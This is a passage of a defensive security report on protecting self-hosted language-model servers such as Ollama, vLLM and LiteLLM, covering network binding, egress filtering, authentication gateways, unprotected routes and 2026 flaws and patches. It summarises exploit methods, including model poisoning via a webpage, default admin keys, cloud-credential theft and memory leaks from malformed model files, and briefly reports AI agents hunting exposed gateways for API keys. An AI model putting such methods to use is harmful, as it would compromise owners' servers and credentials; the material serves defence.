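Accounts of the fix also disagree. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), NVIDIA lists version 0.0.25 both as affected and as containing the repair. Luz said in The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) that version 0.0.35 fixed the flaw on macOS and Linux, and that Windows had no fix. Ollama does still listen on 0.0.0.0 on Windows, according to NVIDIA's guide for that version, *Use a Local Inference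 Server*. Users should install the newest version rather than rely on either number.

By late November, NVIDIA's instructions kept Ollama bound to 127.0.0.1 on every system. On macOS and most Linux machines, containers now connect through a separate program that requires a key. On Windows, where Docker Desktop can reach the local address directly, NemoClaw sends Ollama a test request with a false host name and continues only if Ollama rejects it.

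The exception affects people who have never used NemoClaw. An owner who sets Ollama to listen on a VPN address also loses the Host check. An owner who follows the advice to publish Docker's port on 127.0.0.1 most likely loses it too, because a published port works only if Ollama listens on the container's network address, which is not a loopback address. The 127.0.0.1 binding still keeps out other machines, but keeping out a hostile web page requires a login, which the next section covers.

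### Restricting outgoing connections

Most firewalls let a machine open any outgoing connection. Intruders use this to make open Ollama servers download models from addresses the intruders control. Cornelißen summarises Rapid7's scan of 7,675 open servers on 10 November 2026. On 1,817 of them (24%), the model list contained something downloaded from a bare IP address, and on 1,721 it contained models from free tunnels or throwaway download sites. Some servers had both.

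Egress filtering, in which the owner blocks all outgoing connections except those to a short list of destinations, would have stopped most of these downloads. Large websites often change their IP addresses, so it is easier to list them by name. This requires a proxy, a program that makes connections on the server's behalf. Ollama downloads models only over HTTPS and can send those requests through a proxy. The firewall then has to block all outgoing connections from the server except those to the proxy.

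If Ollama runs in Docker, ufw is again the wrong place for the rule, because Docker routes traffic from containers around ufw, just as it does traffic to them. The rule belongs in the DOCKER-USER chain or on a separate firewall.

The main drawback is upkeep. A list of permitted destinations that contains only Ollama's model library will block downloads from Hugging Face, the largest public collection of open-weight models, as well as operating-system updates, graphics drivers and new Docker images. Even installing Ollama can require more than one destination. On Linux, NVIDIA's tool fetches the installer from a GitHub address, and the installer then fetches the program from ollama.com. A busy administrator may end up permitting so many destinations that the filter offers little protection.

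Anyone can publish a model in Ollama's library or a file on GitHub, so an egress filter that allows those sites does not stop an intruder from fetching an "abliterated" model from them. An owner who rarely changes models can block all downloads and lift the block for a few minutes when needed. No egress filter prevents stolen inference, because the model's replies travel back over the connection the intruder opened.

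The filter should cover the organisation's internal addresses as well as the internet. In August 2026, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47617* (2026) recorded a flaw in NVIDIA Dynamo, a system for running models on many machines. An attacker could make the component that fetches images and other media send requests to addresses of their choice. Attackers can use a server with this kind of flaw to reach systems that are accessible from the server but not from their own machines.

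On a rented cloud machine, one of those systems is usually the metadata service, an internal address where programs collect temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account. A cloud firewall generally does not filter it, so the owner has to restrict it on the machine or in the provider's settings. Three restrictions help:

- Give the machine no cloud permissions at all, or only permission to read the storage that holds its models.
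- Require programs to obtain a session token before the metadata service answers, which defeats the simplest forged requests.
- Block containers from reaching the service unless they need it.

These settings can break programs that save logs or load models from cloud storage, usually with an error that does not mention the metadata service.

Credentials stored in files need the same care. In Rapid7's scan, model lists on 55 servers contained traces of attempts to read files such as password lists and Amazon cloud settings. On ten of those servers, the attempts targeted the private key to the owner's Ollama account. Cornelißen notes that there is no evidence the attempts succeeded. An owner who runs only local models can set `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1`. This turns off Ollama's cloud models and web search, removing one way for a stranger to spend the owner's money. Alerts on unusual outgoing traffic,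 which a later section covers, can catch some of what a filter lets through.

### A layout for a small company

In a company with twenty employees and one GPU server, the server would often share a network with the laptops, printers and guest Wi-Fi, all of which could reach it. Segmentation puts the server on its own network, with a firewall between it and everything else. Most business-grade routers and switches can do this without new cabling, by dividing one physical network into several virtual ones.

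In this layout, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1. An authentication gateway on the same machine accepts encrypted connections on port 443 and passes approved requests to Ollama.

| Connection from | Connection to | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | GPU server | Block |
| Office computers | GPU server, port 443 | Allow |
| Remote staff on the VPN | GPU server, port 443 | Allow |
| Administrator's computer | GPU server, remote login | Allow |
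| Guest Wi-Fi, printers, cameras | GPU server | Block |
| GPU server | Office computers, file server, accounts system | Block |
| GPU server | Proxy | Allow |
| Proxy | Model library and update sites | Allow |
| Backup machine | GPU server, backup port | Allow |

The backup machine collects files from the GPU server, so the GPU server never needs permission to connect to the backups. An intruder who takes over the GPU server can still read whatever is on it and interfere with the model, but has no direct route to the accounts system. An infected laptop can reach only the gateway on the server.

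The layout becomes harder to maintain once the model has to do more than chat. If employees want it to search company documents, somebody has to open a path from the GPU server to the file server. Read-only access to a single folder is much safer than access to the whole file server. Copying the relevant documents to the GPU server avoids the connection, but the copies go out of date. An agent that acts on company systems should run on a separate machine with its own limited credentials. Otherwise, anyone who takes over the model server also gets the agent's permissions.

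Little measured evidence shows that segmentation limits damage, and no published study appears to have compared break-ins at segmented and unsegmented model servers. The nearest evidence concerns filtering by internet providers. Xie and colleagues rescanned 15 blocks of provider addresses in India, China and the United States that other researchers had scanned for a 2021 study. They found 244.9 million devices, up from 52.7 million, but the number with an open web service on port 8080 had fallen from 3.5 million to 78,000. They attribute the decline to tighter filtering by providers.

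That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is rough. The new scan covered only part of each block, and a single Indian mobile network accounted for 95% of the growth in devices. The study also measured how many devices strangers could reach, not what intruders did after breaking into one. The argument for segmenting a model server therefore rests mainly on the fact that an intruder who controls the server can attack only the systems it can reach.

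## Putting authentication in front of the model

An authentication gateway checks who is making a request, and what they are requesting, before passing it to the model server. Ollama's local interface has no login, so the owner has to add one in front of it. A firewall filters connections by network address, so it can't distinguish between people on the same office network, and everyone it lets through to an Ollama server with no gateway can delete the models. Insecurestack suggests a gateway for owners who really need access from outside, with a private network as the alternative.

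### A request through the gateway

Suppose an employee of the small company described above asks the model a question from a laptop. On the GPU server, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1 and the gateway accepts connections on port 443.

1. The laptop opens an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. The gateway's certificate proves its name, and nobody on the network in between can read the employee's key or question.
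2. The gateway takes the API key from the request and computes its hash, a scrambled form from which nobody can work out a long random key. It looks for the hash in its list of users. A thief who copies the list gets no usable keys.
3. It checks whether this user may use this route and this model.
4. It checks whether the user has any quota left.
5. It removes the employee's key, adds one of its own if the model server can check keys, and forwards the request.
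6. As the reply streams back, it counts the tokens and writes a log entry with the user, time and model.

If a check fails, the gateway rejects the request before it reaches the model server. In Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication*, a request without a key gets a 401 error and one with a wrong key gets a 403.

AulendurForge's small gateway for vLLM follows much the same pattern. It sorts routes into chat, completions and embeddings, and a key works only for the groups its owner has been given. Its usage records contain token counts, and in the documentation AulendurForge advises against logging sensitive text. Logs of full prompts would be useful for investigating abuse (a later section covers this), but they would also be more confidential material to protect.

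Requests are a poor unit for quotas because they differ so much in size. By default, a user can ask for up to 16,384 separate replies in a single request to vLLM, and the vLLM project suggests lowering the limit to around 64 or 128 on public servers. Tokens are a better unit, but the length of a reply isn't known in advance. The gateway can either cap the length of each reply or subtract the tokens afterwards, which lets a user exceed the quota by one long reply.

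A login also keeps out the hostile web pages described in the previous section. The browser associates the page with the attacker's domain, so it does not send the password it saved for the gateway, and the gateway's certificate does not match that domain. The page could still send requests to Ollama's own port, so Ollama should stay on 127.0.0.1, where its Host check works.

An obscure address is no substitute for a login, because the authorities that issue public certificates record the names on them in public logs. A server called `ollama.example.com` appears there within minutes of getting its certificate. Intruder, a company that sells security scanning, reported in The Hacker News (2026) that it had used these logs to find about 2 million hosts with a million exposed services.

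### Delay and running cost

Looking up a key in memory takes well under a millisecond, and a query to a database on the same machine usually takes a few milliseconds. A new TLS connection over the internet adds perhaps 20 to 100 milliseconds, but later requests can reuse it. These are rough estimates because independent measurements of complete gateways are scarce.

The model takes far longer than the gateway. At 30 tokens per second, a 300-token reply takes ten seconds, so ten milliseconds in the gateway add 0.1%. Even in the very short exchange from Ollama's documentation, which took 0.17 seconds, they would add only 6%.

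Owners of vLLM servers can measure the delay an authenticating proxy adds by running vLLM's benchmark with and without the proxy. *Vllm bench serve + Bearer API key + HTTPS*, a thread on vLLM's forum, explains how to run the benchmark through an HTTPS proxy that requires an API key.

Poor settings cause much longer waits than the checks do. nginx, a widely used web server that often serves as a gateway, has defaults meant for ordinary websites:

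- It collects parts of a reply before sending them on, so the text may arrive in bursts.
- It gives up if the model server sends nothing for 60 seconds, which can happen while a large model loads.
- It rejects requests larger than one megabyte, and a single photograph can exceed that.

The owner can change each of these with one line. Content filters are harder to speed up, because using a second model to inspect every question or answer can add seconds.

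nginx is free and can run on the GPU server itself. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, charges nothing, and a domain name costs about $10 to $15 a year. A larger gateway with its own database might need a small rented machine at $10 to $30 a month. The owner's time is the main expense, especially the time spent on updates.

### Types of credential

A reverse proxy, such as nginx, receives requests on behalf of another server. Proxies differ in the credentials they require from users. A dedicated LLM gateway such as LiteLLM usually requires API keys and also provides budgets, permissions for individual models and connections to paid services.

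| Method | Strength | Set-up | Handling of keys | Automated clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse proxy with a password | Fair if the password is long and nobody shares it | An hour or two | One file of users, with changes by hand | Works only if the client can send a web password |
| Reverse proxy with API keys | Good if the keys are long and random | An hour or two | One key per person or program, so the owner can cancel each separately | Very good |
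| Single sign-on | Very good with a second proof of identity | A day or so | Access ends when the company closes the account | Poor without separate credentials for programs |
| Client certificates | Very good, because the secret need not leave the device | A day or more | The owner has to issue, renew and revoke certificates | Good for servers, poor for many chat programs |
| Dedicated LLM gateway | Depends on its settings and updates | An afternoon, then regular upkeep | Keys with budgets and expiry dates | Very good |

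The password is inconvenient because many clients that use OpenAI's format have no way to send one. They put their API key in the Authorization header, the part of the request where browsers and other programs send web passwords.

Single sign-on lets people use their company account. It suits a chat website, where the browser can redirect to the company's login page and back, but an unattended script cannot fill in that page. With client certificates, the device proves its identity while setting up the encrypted connection, so the gateway can reject an unknown device regardless of the route it requests. Certificates work well for connections between two machines that the same administrator controls.

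For twenty employees and one Ollama server, a reverse proxy with a separate API key for each person and program is probably the best choice. Red Hat calls API keys "basic protection" and recommends adding encryption. It also advises keeping keys out of source code and storing them in environment variables (settings outside the program) or in software made for storing secrets. Environment variables can also leak, because people often keep them in a file named `.env` and then publish it by accident. Mažonaitė (2026) describes the scale of this mistake in *Millions of Publicly Exposed .env Files Put Internet Services at Risk*.

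### Routes that the key does not protect

vLLM has a built-in key, and an owner who switches it on could reasonably conclude that the server is locked. vLLM's documentation from October 2026 shows otherwise.

| Part of the interface | Key required? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Routes under `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` and `/cohere` | Yes | Chat, completions, embeddings, list of models |
| `/invocations` | No | Runs the model, just as the protected routes do |
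| `/pooling`, `/classify`, `/score`, `/rerank`, `/generative_scoring` | No | Run the model for scoring and classification |
| `/pause`, `/abort_requests`, `/scale_elastic_ep` | No | Stop or disrupt everyone's work |
| `/update_weights` | No | Changes the model's parameters |
| `/health`, `/version`, `/load`, `/tokenize` | No | Give information about the server or split text into tokens |
| gRPC, a second interface on its own port, off by default | No | Runs, pauses or shuts down the model, without encryption |

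Some of these routes exist only for certain models or settings, but a stranger without a key may still be able to use, stop or alter the model. The documentation for an older version of vLLM lists only `/v1` as protected, so owners need to check the page for the version they run.

vLLM's built-in key also gives users and administrators the same access. If the owner has allowed vLLM to load adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour), anyone with the key can load one through a `/v1` route. The key does not cover routes that plugins add outside the four protected groups.

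Dedicated gateways have had the same kind of gap. LiteLLM checks most requests in one place, but used separate code for requests to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). That code had to accept tokens meant for other services, such as GitHub, so it let requests through when it did not recognise the token, even if the token was invented. In another case, Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes a missing permission check on the route that changes LiteLLM's settings. An account meant only to view the settings could change them and then read files on the server.

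### An allow-list for chat

vLLM recommends putting a reverse proxy in front of the server and permitting only the routes that users need. The following nginx rules do this for an Ollama server. They belong inside a server block that already has a certificate.

```
location = /api/chat {
    auth_basic           "Model server";
    auth_basic_user_file /etc/nginx/model-users;
    proxy_pass           http://127.0.0.1:11434/api/chat;
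    proxy_buffering      off;
}

location / {
    return 403;
}
```

The first rule matches one exact route, requires a username and password, and forwards the request to Ollama's chat route. The second blocks every other route, even for users with a valid password. This includes the routes for downloading, creating, copying, uploading and deleting models, as well as any route added in a later version of Ollama, which a list of forbidden routes would miss. The example uses a password because nginx has password checking built in; checking API keys takes a few more lines.

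Most chat programs need access to a few more endpoints. A program that shows a menu of models has to read `/api/tags`, and one that uses OpenAI's format needs `/v1/chat/completions` and usually `/v1/models`. Each endpoint gets its own rule requiring the same login. The administrator can still manage models by logging in to the machine itself.

A plain nginx rule checks the route but not the contents of the request, so a user can request any model on the server, including Ollama's paid cloud models if the owner has signed in. A user can also request a context window large enough to fill the graphics card's memory. A dedicated LLM gateway can read the model's name and reject the request. With nginx alone, the owner has to turn off cloud models in Ollama and accept that any user can use any local model.

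### The path around the gateway

A gateway protects only the requests that pass through it. If Ollama still listens on 0.0.0.0, strangers can bypass the gateway on port 443 and connect directly to port 11434, which requires no login. This is easy to miss because an owner who adds a gateway to an existing server may have opened port 11434 months earlier, with a router rule, a tunnel or Docker's `-p` option. The new login page works, so the owner may not suspect that the old path is still open.

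As in the previous section, Ollama should listen on 127.0.0.1, or its port should stay unpublished if it runs in Docker, and the owner should shut down any old tunnel. If the gateway and the model server run on separate machines, a firewall should let only the gateway connect to the model server.

vLLM needs particular care here because it can open more than one port. PyTorch, the software library underneath it, may open another on every network the machine is on, even when the model runs on a single machine. vLLM's documentation says that PyTorch's communication between processes accepts connections from anywhere without checks, and advises blocking every incoming port except the one for the main interface. Behind a gateway, the owner can restrict that port as well and also set vLLM's built-in key, so that an intruder who gets past the firewall still needs a key for the main routes.

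An owner can test this setup with three requests from an outside network. The first, to the model server's own port, should get no answer. The second, to the gateway without a credential, should be refused. The third, to the gateway with a valid credential, asks to delete a model that does not exist and should also be refused. Many owners would probably stop testing once they see the password prompt, which confirms only the second result.

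### What a gateway to paid models holds

A reverse proxy in front of one Ollama server contains little worth stealing, but a LiteLLM gateway contains much more. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, an intruder who takes over the gateway can reach the master key that controls it, the password to its database, and the owner's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and every other connected service. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the key that decrypts them is on the same machine. The intruder can also read prompts and replies as they pass through.

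In February 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz used the search engine Shodan to find 3,074 LiteLLM gateways and tested whether each one accepted `sk-1234`, the example master key in LiteLLM's setup guide. The key worked on 294 of them, or 9.6% (Shriki, *Off Guard*, 2026). Of those, 191 had no master key and would have accepted any key, and the other 103 still used the example (The Hacker News, *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key*, 2026).

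LiteLLM's master key is the administrator's password, and setting it turns authentication on. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway started without a master key gave every visitor administrator access.

Some of the 294 unlocked gateways may have been tests with no valuable keys. The count is also out of date. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 LiteLLM instances, but Wiz thinks most were decoys or test systems, so the two scans cannot be used to tell whether owners have become more careful.

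In Wiz's tests, a LiteLLM administrator could also obtain the machine's temporary cloud credentials. LiteLLM lets administrators create a route that forwards requests to any address, including the cloud's internal metadata service, which returned the credentials. Requiring a session token, one of the precautions in the previous section, did not prevent this, because LiteLLM can forward the extra headers that the token requires. Giving the machine no cloud permissions would still have limited the damage. Nobody has reported an attack of this kind on a real gateway.

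Wiz found that an administrator could run code with full control of the gateway's container. LiteLLM considers the flaw less serious than Wiz does, and rated it 2.1 out of 10 because it requires an administrator's account. That rating makes sense for a gateway whose administrators are trusted employees, but anyone who had read the setup guide could get administrator access to the 294 gateways in the scan.

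### LiteLLM's other incidents in 2026

The MCP flaw was the most dangerous for owners who had set a proper master key, because it required no account. It affected versions before 1.84.0, and Wiz confirmed it on hundreds of gateways. An intruder could use any tool the owner had made available to all users, such as a database search. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes attackers exploiting LiteLLM, mining cryptocurrency and trying to extract credentials on Wiz's decoys.

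Other attackers looked for gateways with weak settings. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports attempts to make gateways send their stored keys to an outside address. These attempts succeed only if the owner has set no master key or has kept the example key. Amazon found AI agents searching for exposed gateways that held API keys, according to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026). Microsoft found that attackers had used two further flaws to install cryptocurrency-mining software on LiteLLM gateways and steal API keys, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure*.

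An ordinary user's account was also enough to take over a gateway. Obsidian Security combined three flaws to give a default account with few permissions administrator access and then run code on the server. It scored the combination 9.9 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2026), and version 1.83.14 fixes all three. At a company, one employee's stolen key could therefore have exposed every secret in the gateway.

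Updating does not help once someone has copied the master key. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes an attack that used a leaked master key nobody had revoked. The attackers used the key to obtain GitHub access tokens, then published a malicious software package that stole credentials from people who installed it.

LiteLLM's developers fixed many flaws quickly. *Race Against The Patch* (STAR Labs, 2026) describes how the team, preparing for the hacking contest Pwn2Own, had to build four successive attacks because new versions of LiteLLM broke the earlier ones. The team also had several attacks that needed no account, but could not enter them because they relied on settings that LiteLLM does not use by default. Owners do change such settings in practice, so these attacks were probably a greater risk than the contest rules implied.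 In mid-October, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more flaws and advised updating immediately.

LiteLLM's popularity explains some of this attention. Wiz found it in about a third of the cloud environments it has data on. Rival products have problems too. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) describes a gateway that let strangers run commands if its owner had left the management login off.

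### One entry point or many

The argument for putting a gateway in front of paid services is that a company has to store the secret keys for those services anyway. Without a gateway, every application has its own copy of the company's OpenAI or Anthropic key, in settings files and on laptops, and a leak from any of them exposes the real key. A gateway gives applications substitute keys that work only at the gateway. The owner can limit or cancel one substitute key without affecting the others, and can see who is using what.

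The argument against using a gateway is that an intruder who breaks into it gets all the provider keys at once. The incidents of 2026 show that this is a realistic danger, and that a busy, complicated gateway has many routes where a check can be missing.

This objection is weak against a simple reverse proxy in front of a local model, because the proxy holds no provider keys. If it failed completely, the model server would be about as exposed as it was without the proxy, although an intruder who controlled the proxy could also read the traffic. Adding one to a server that has to be reachable is almost always an improvement.

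The objection is a good reason to keep LiteLLM and similar products off the public internet. Employees can connect over a VPN, or through a reverse proxy that permits only the chat routes. That allow-list would have kept strangers from reaching the MCP route, the settings route and the connection test in any version of LiteLLM. Spending caps set with each provider limit the loss if somebody steals the keys anyway. If the gateway has its own provider keys, the operator can cancel them all quickly without disrupting anything else.

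A company that runs only its own models has little reason to install such a gateway unless it needs budgets or permissions for individual models.

### How many owners require a login

Very few exposed AI services appear to have a login. Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, and that roughly 700 of them (2%) had an HTTP authentication gate. Mysterium sells VPN subscriptions and regularly publishes studies of exposed systems, so it benefits from alarming figures.

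The 2% is based only on servers that a scan can reach and recognise, so it is not the share of all model servers that have a login. Servers on private networks never appear, and a well-configured gateway may return only a refusal, with no sign of the model behind it. The count therefore leaves out servers run by many of the most careful owners. A scan that looks only for HTTP-level refusals would also miss applications that load normally and then show a login form.

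Wiz's figures appear to show the opposite, since about 90% of the LiteLLM gateways it found rejected the example key. The difference is not surprising, because people install LiteLLM to manage access and have to enter provider keys that cost money. Ollama users may only want to try a model, and to require a login they have to find, install and maintain a second program.

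## Safer defaults and patches from software makers

Ollama's developers could build a login into Ollama itself, so that owners wouldn't need a separate gateway program. They would write the code once, and every later installation would include it. Having the login on by default would also protect people who never read security advice. Without it, each owner has to learn about the problem, choose a gateway and set it up correctly, and thousands have not.

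A new default does much less to protect servers that are already running. Owners get it only when they update, and updates usually keep the old settings. Another company's product can also undo it, as NVIDIA's NemoClaw did.

### Why Ollama has no login

Users have been asking Ollama to add a login since October 2023. *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), by LeakIX, a search engine for exposed systems, collects the maintainers' replies on GitHub. In September 2024, a contributor submitted working code for a password check. Co-founder Jeffrey Morgan turned it down and suggested "a proxy in front of Ollama for the time being".

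That December, Morgan explained that people need many kinds of authentication, so the team tries to keep Ollama "focused on serving an http API" that nginx and similar programs can protect. In January 2025, another project member said, "ollama is an LLM inference engine. Other functionality is added by external projects."

Ollama states in its documentation that the local interface "does not require authentication", and its security policy lists "securing access to hosted instances" among the steps users should take themselves.

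The case against a built-in login has some merit. A simple password would not suit a company that needs single sign-on. A partial login can mislead owners into thinking their servers are protected, as with vLLM's key, which leaves many routes open. A login would also be a nuisance for the many people who use Ollama only on their own computer.

LeakIX agrees that proxies work but objects that hardly anyone sets one up. In its account, the typical owner changes `OLLAMA_HOST` and does nothing more. LeakIX found 12,269 open Ollama servers in February 2026, but its count, like Mysterium's, misses servers behind a working proxy, so it can't show what share of owners have set one up. LeakIX estimates that an optional key would take one setting and about 20 lines of code.

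The llama.cpp engine, on which Ollama was first built, can require an API key, so the argument that a login does not belong in an inference engine is weak. Its maintainers accepted ShadovvBeast's *Implement optional API Key Authentication for Secure Server-Client Communication* (2023) that December. The server requires no key unless the owner sets one.

Leaving the login to proxies also causes problems for owners who do add a login. In the JetBrains support thread *AI Chat Ollama API Key*, a user could not connect the JetBrains programming assistant to their company's Ollama server, which required a key, because the assistant had nowhere to enter one for Ollama. The suggested solution was to add another proxy. If Ollama had even an optional key, makers of client programs would have a standard to support.

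### Whether a missing login is a vulnerability

In December 2025, CVE, the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, added an entry for the missing login. MITRE's *CVE-2025-63389* (2025) classifies it as "Missing Authentication for Critical Function" and gives it a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Insecurestack cites a score of 10.0 from Tenable, which makes the vulnerability scanner Nessus. An older scanner check in the Vulners database has an automatically generated score of 7.5.

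The 9.8 score applies when an attacker can reach the server over a network, which is the case for an exposed server but not for an ordinary new installation. A critical alert is reasonable when a scanner has just found an open server, but the score is misleading for a new installation.

Treating the missing login as an ordinary flaw has also produced bad advice. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-52239 · Ollama · Ollama* (2025) tells owners to update to a version later than 0.12.3, as if a newer version had added a login. Kodem's *CVE-2025-63389* lists versions up to 0.13.5 as affected and gives no fixed version. In late November 2026, Ollama's documentation still described the local interface as having no login, so updating leaves a server just as open. A scanner that only compares version numbers might then report the problem as solved.

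The maintainers of llama.cpp state in *SECURITY.md* that none of the topics in its guidance on secure use count as vulnerabilities.

MicroSec's *Disclosure of Critical Vulnerability in Ollama AI Model Server* (2025) disagrees with Ollama mostly about who should protect the server. It agrees with Ollama on how the program behaves and recommends much the same remedies: proxies, firewalls and regular checks. Its more useful criticism is that Ollama gives no warning when an owner makes the server reachable from other machines.

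### Comparing frameworks

If built-in logins work, programs that have them should answer fewer requests from strangers. Hou and colleagues tested this in April 2025 by sending requests without credentials to the services they had found. They give two figures for Ollama, "over 10%" and "over 35%", and describe both as shares of requests, but both are based on the share of services that gave any answer.

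| Program | Services probed | Services that answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, small sample, all replies | 877 | 309 | 35.2% |
| Ollama, small sample, without stock replies | 877 | 134 | 15.3% |
| Ollama, all services found | 155,423 | 22,831 | 14.7% |
| Llamafile | 39 | 4 | about 10% |
| llama.cpp | 4,234 | 319 | 7.5% |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 1,626 | 6.6% |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 19 | 0.3% |
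| Gradio | 9,729 | 6 | 0.06% |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 7 | 0.02% |

The best single figure for Ollama is 14.7%. The 35% figure comes from the small sample and includes generic stock replies that contained no real output from Ollama. Ollama and Llamafile both passed the "over 10%" threshold.

Even that figure does not measure the share of Ollama servers without a login, because the services that did not respond may have been switched off, moved to another address or protected, and some were perhaps never Ollama. Only about 300 services answered a request to generate text, which Hou and colleagues attribute to what the servers were running at the time or how their owners had configured them. Such a request has to name a model installed on the server, so the low number may have more to do with how the researchers wrote the requests.

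Open WebUI, a chat website that people often put in front of Ollama, is the best evidence for a built-in login. The first visitor creates an administrator account, and everyone must then log in. The results for other software are less clear. Gradio, a toolkit for building demonstration pages, often returned errors because its interface was not designed for direct requests. vLLM requires no key by default, yet almost none of its services answered. Jupyter Notebook, a programming tool, requires a login by default, but 6.6% of its services answered because one route gives the version number to anyone.

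The ranking therefore can't show how much exposure a login would prevent.

### What happened when databases changed their defaults

LeakIX compares Ollama to three databases whose makers tightened their defaults after years of break-ins.

| Program | Old default | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Redis | Accepted connections from any network, no password | From 2016 (version 3.2), refused outside connections unless the owner had set a password or chosen a bind address |
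| MongoDB | Accepted connections from any network, no login | Accepted only local connections, from 2014 in the official Linux packages (2.6) and from 2017 everywhere (3.6) |
| Elasticsearch | Accepted connections from any network, no login | Accepted only local connections from 2015 (2.0), and switched on security features, including a login, from 2022 (8.0) |

MongoDB's change did not quickly reduce exposure. John Matherly, the founder of Shodan, counted about 30,000 open MongoDB databases in July 2015 and at least 35,000 that December, more than a year after the Linux packages had changed. Many were running version 3.0, which was released after the change. Matherly thought their owners had either loosened the setting themselves or kept an old configuration file when they upgraded. LeakIX reports that attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases in January 2017 and demanded ransoms.

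Redis servers without a password also remained a problem. Risk Based Security found about 30,000 in 2016, around the time the default changed. Censys found 39,405 in 2022, and Wiz found about 60,000 in 2025. The three companies used different methods, and Redis became more popular over those years, so the rise does not mean that the new default failed. In the Censys count, about 89% of Redis servers on the public internet required a password.

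The MongoDB and Redis counts show that open databases were still common years after the makers had acted. None of the counts followed individual servers, so they can't show how long a typical old installation lasted. There appear to be no comparable counts for Elasticsearch before and after version 8.0.

The comparison between MongoDB and Ollama is weaker than LeakIX suggests, because Ollama already accepts only local connections by default. MongoDB's main change was to adopt the same default, and it still does not require a login on a standard installation. Many exposed Ollama servers resemble the newer MongoDB databases that Matherly described, whose owners had probably overridden a safe setting.

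Redis's protected mode is the closest model for a further step. Ollama could refuse requests from other machines until the owner sets a key, or generate a key the first time somebody changes the bind address. This would catch owners as they make the mistake, but it would also break many legitimate installations when they updated. Docker makes the change harder because Ollama in a container has to listen on a non-local address even when the owner has published the port safely. The official Redis image for Docker avoids this problem by switching protected mode off, which leaves users unprotected if they publish the port.

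A warning wouldn't break anything, but few people would see it if Ollama was running in the background. An optional key would also be easy to add, and would help owners who already want a login. Other owners are likely to change what they do only if a key is required.

The makers of model servers are also under less pressure to act than database makers, because attacks on their software are less obvious. The owner of a hijacked model server may notice only slow replies, whereas a ransom note in an empty database is hard to miss.

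### Two serious flaws and their patches

Software makers also patch flaws that let intruders do more than the program's routes normally allow. The two best-known flaws in Ollama are Probllama and Bleeding Llama.

| | Probllama (CVE-2024-37032) | Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482) |
|---|---|---|
| What a stranger could do | Run their own code on the server | Read parts of the server's memory |
| Reported to Ollama | 5 May 2024 | 2 February 2026 |
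| Fixed version | 0.1.34, 8 May 2024 | 0.17.1, 25 February 2026 |
| Details published | 24 June 2024 | 1 May 2026 |

**Probllama** was a flaw in how Ollama downloaded models. The description that comes with a model contains an identifier for each file, and Ollama used it without checking its format. An intruder who controlled the download source could replace an identifier with a file path, make Ollama write a file outside its model folder, and so take over the server. In Docker, Ollama usually runs as root, the account with full control of the container.

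In February 2026, 21 months after the fix, LeakIX found roughly 1,000 servers still running vulnerable versions, about 8% of the open servers it counted. This shows that some owners leave a server on the internet for a long time without updating it, or install very old versions. Many of the other servers were probably set up after the fix came out, so the figures don't show that 92% of owners installed the patch.

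**Bleeding Llama** was a flaw in Ollama that let an intruder copy data from a server's memory using a model file that misstated its own size. A file in GGUF, the format Ollama uses, lists where each block of the model's parameters begins and how long it is. Ollama did not check those numbers. If they pointed past the end of the file, Ollama read whatever was next in memory and saved it in a new model, which the intruder could upload to their own machine. The memory could contain other people's prompts, and Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* warns that data from connected coding assistants and agents was also at risk. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the fix compares the stated sizes with the file's real size before reading.

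Ollama produced the fix in 23 days, but most owners had no way of knowing it was urgent. Indusface's timeline shows that Dor Attias, a researcher at the security company Cyera, warned Ollama on 26 February about releasing the fix without marking it as a security update. Attias requested a CVE number from MITRE in March but got no reply. Echo assigned one on 28 April and published the entry three days later.

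The fix was public for 65 days before its purpose was disclosed. Because Ollama's source code is open, an attacker could have found the flaw in that time by comparing the versions before and after the fix, while an owner deciding whether to update saw what looked like a routine release. CISA knew of no attacks when it assessed the flaw on 4 May, but judged that attackers could automate them.

Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) followed on 5 May and estimated that 300,000 servers were exposed, a figure that a later section examines. Two days later, ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) repeated the warning in Thailand. According to Borecraft, Ollama had reached version 0.23.2 by then, so owners who updated regularly already had the fix. Nobody appears to have published data on how quickly exposed servers moved to 0.17.1.

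Updating takes more effort on the machines that need it most. Ollama's desktop versions for macOS and Windows download updates automatically, but most rented servers run Linux, where the owner has to run the installer again. Docker users have to fetch a new image and recreate the container. Automatic updates also carry risks. Borecraft also describes a flaw in Ollama's Windows updater, which did not check that downloads came from Ollama.

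### Why a patched server is still open

The patches for Probllama and Bleeding Llama each fix one coding error, but the API routes an attacker would have used still accept requests from anyone, because Ollama's developers intend them to work without a login.

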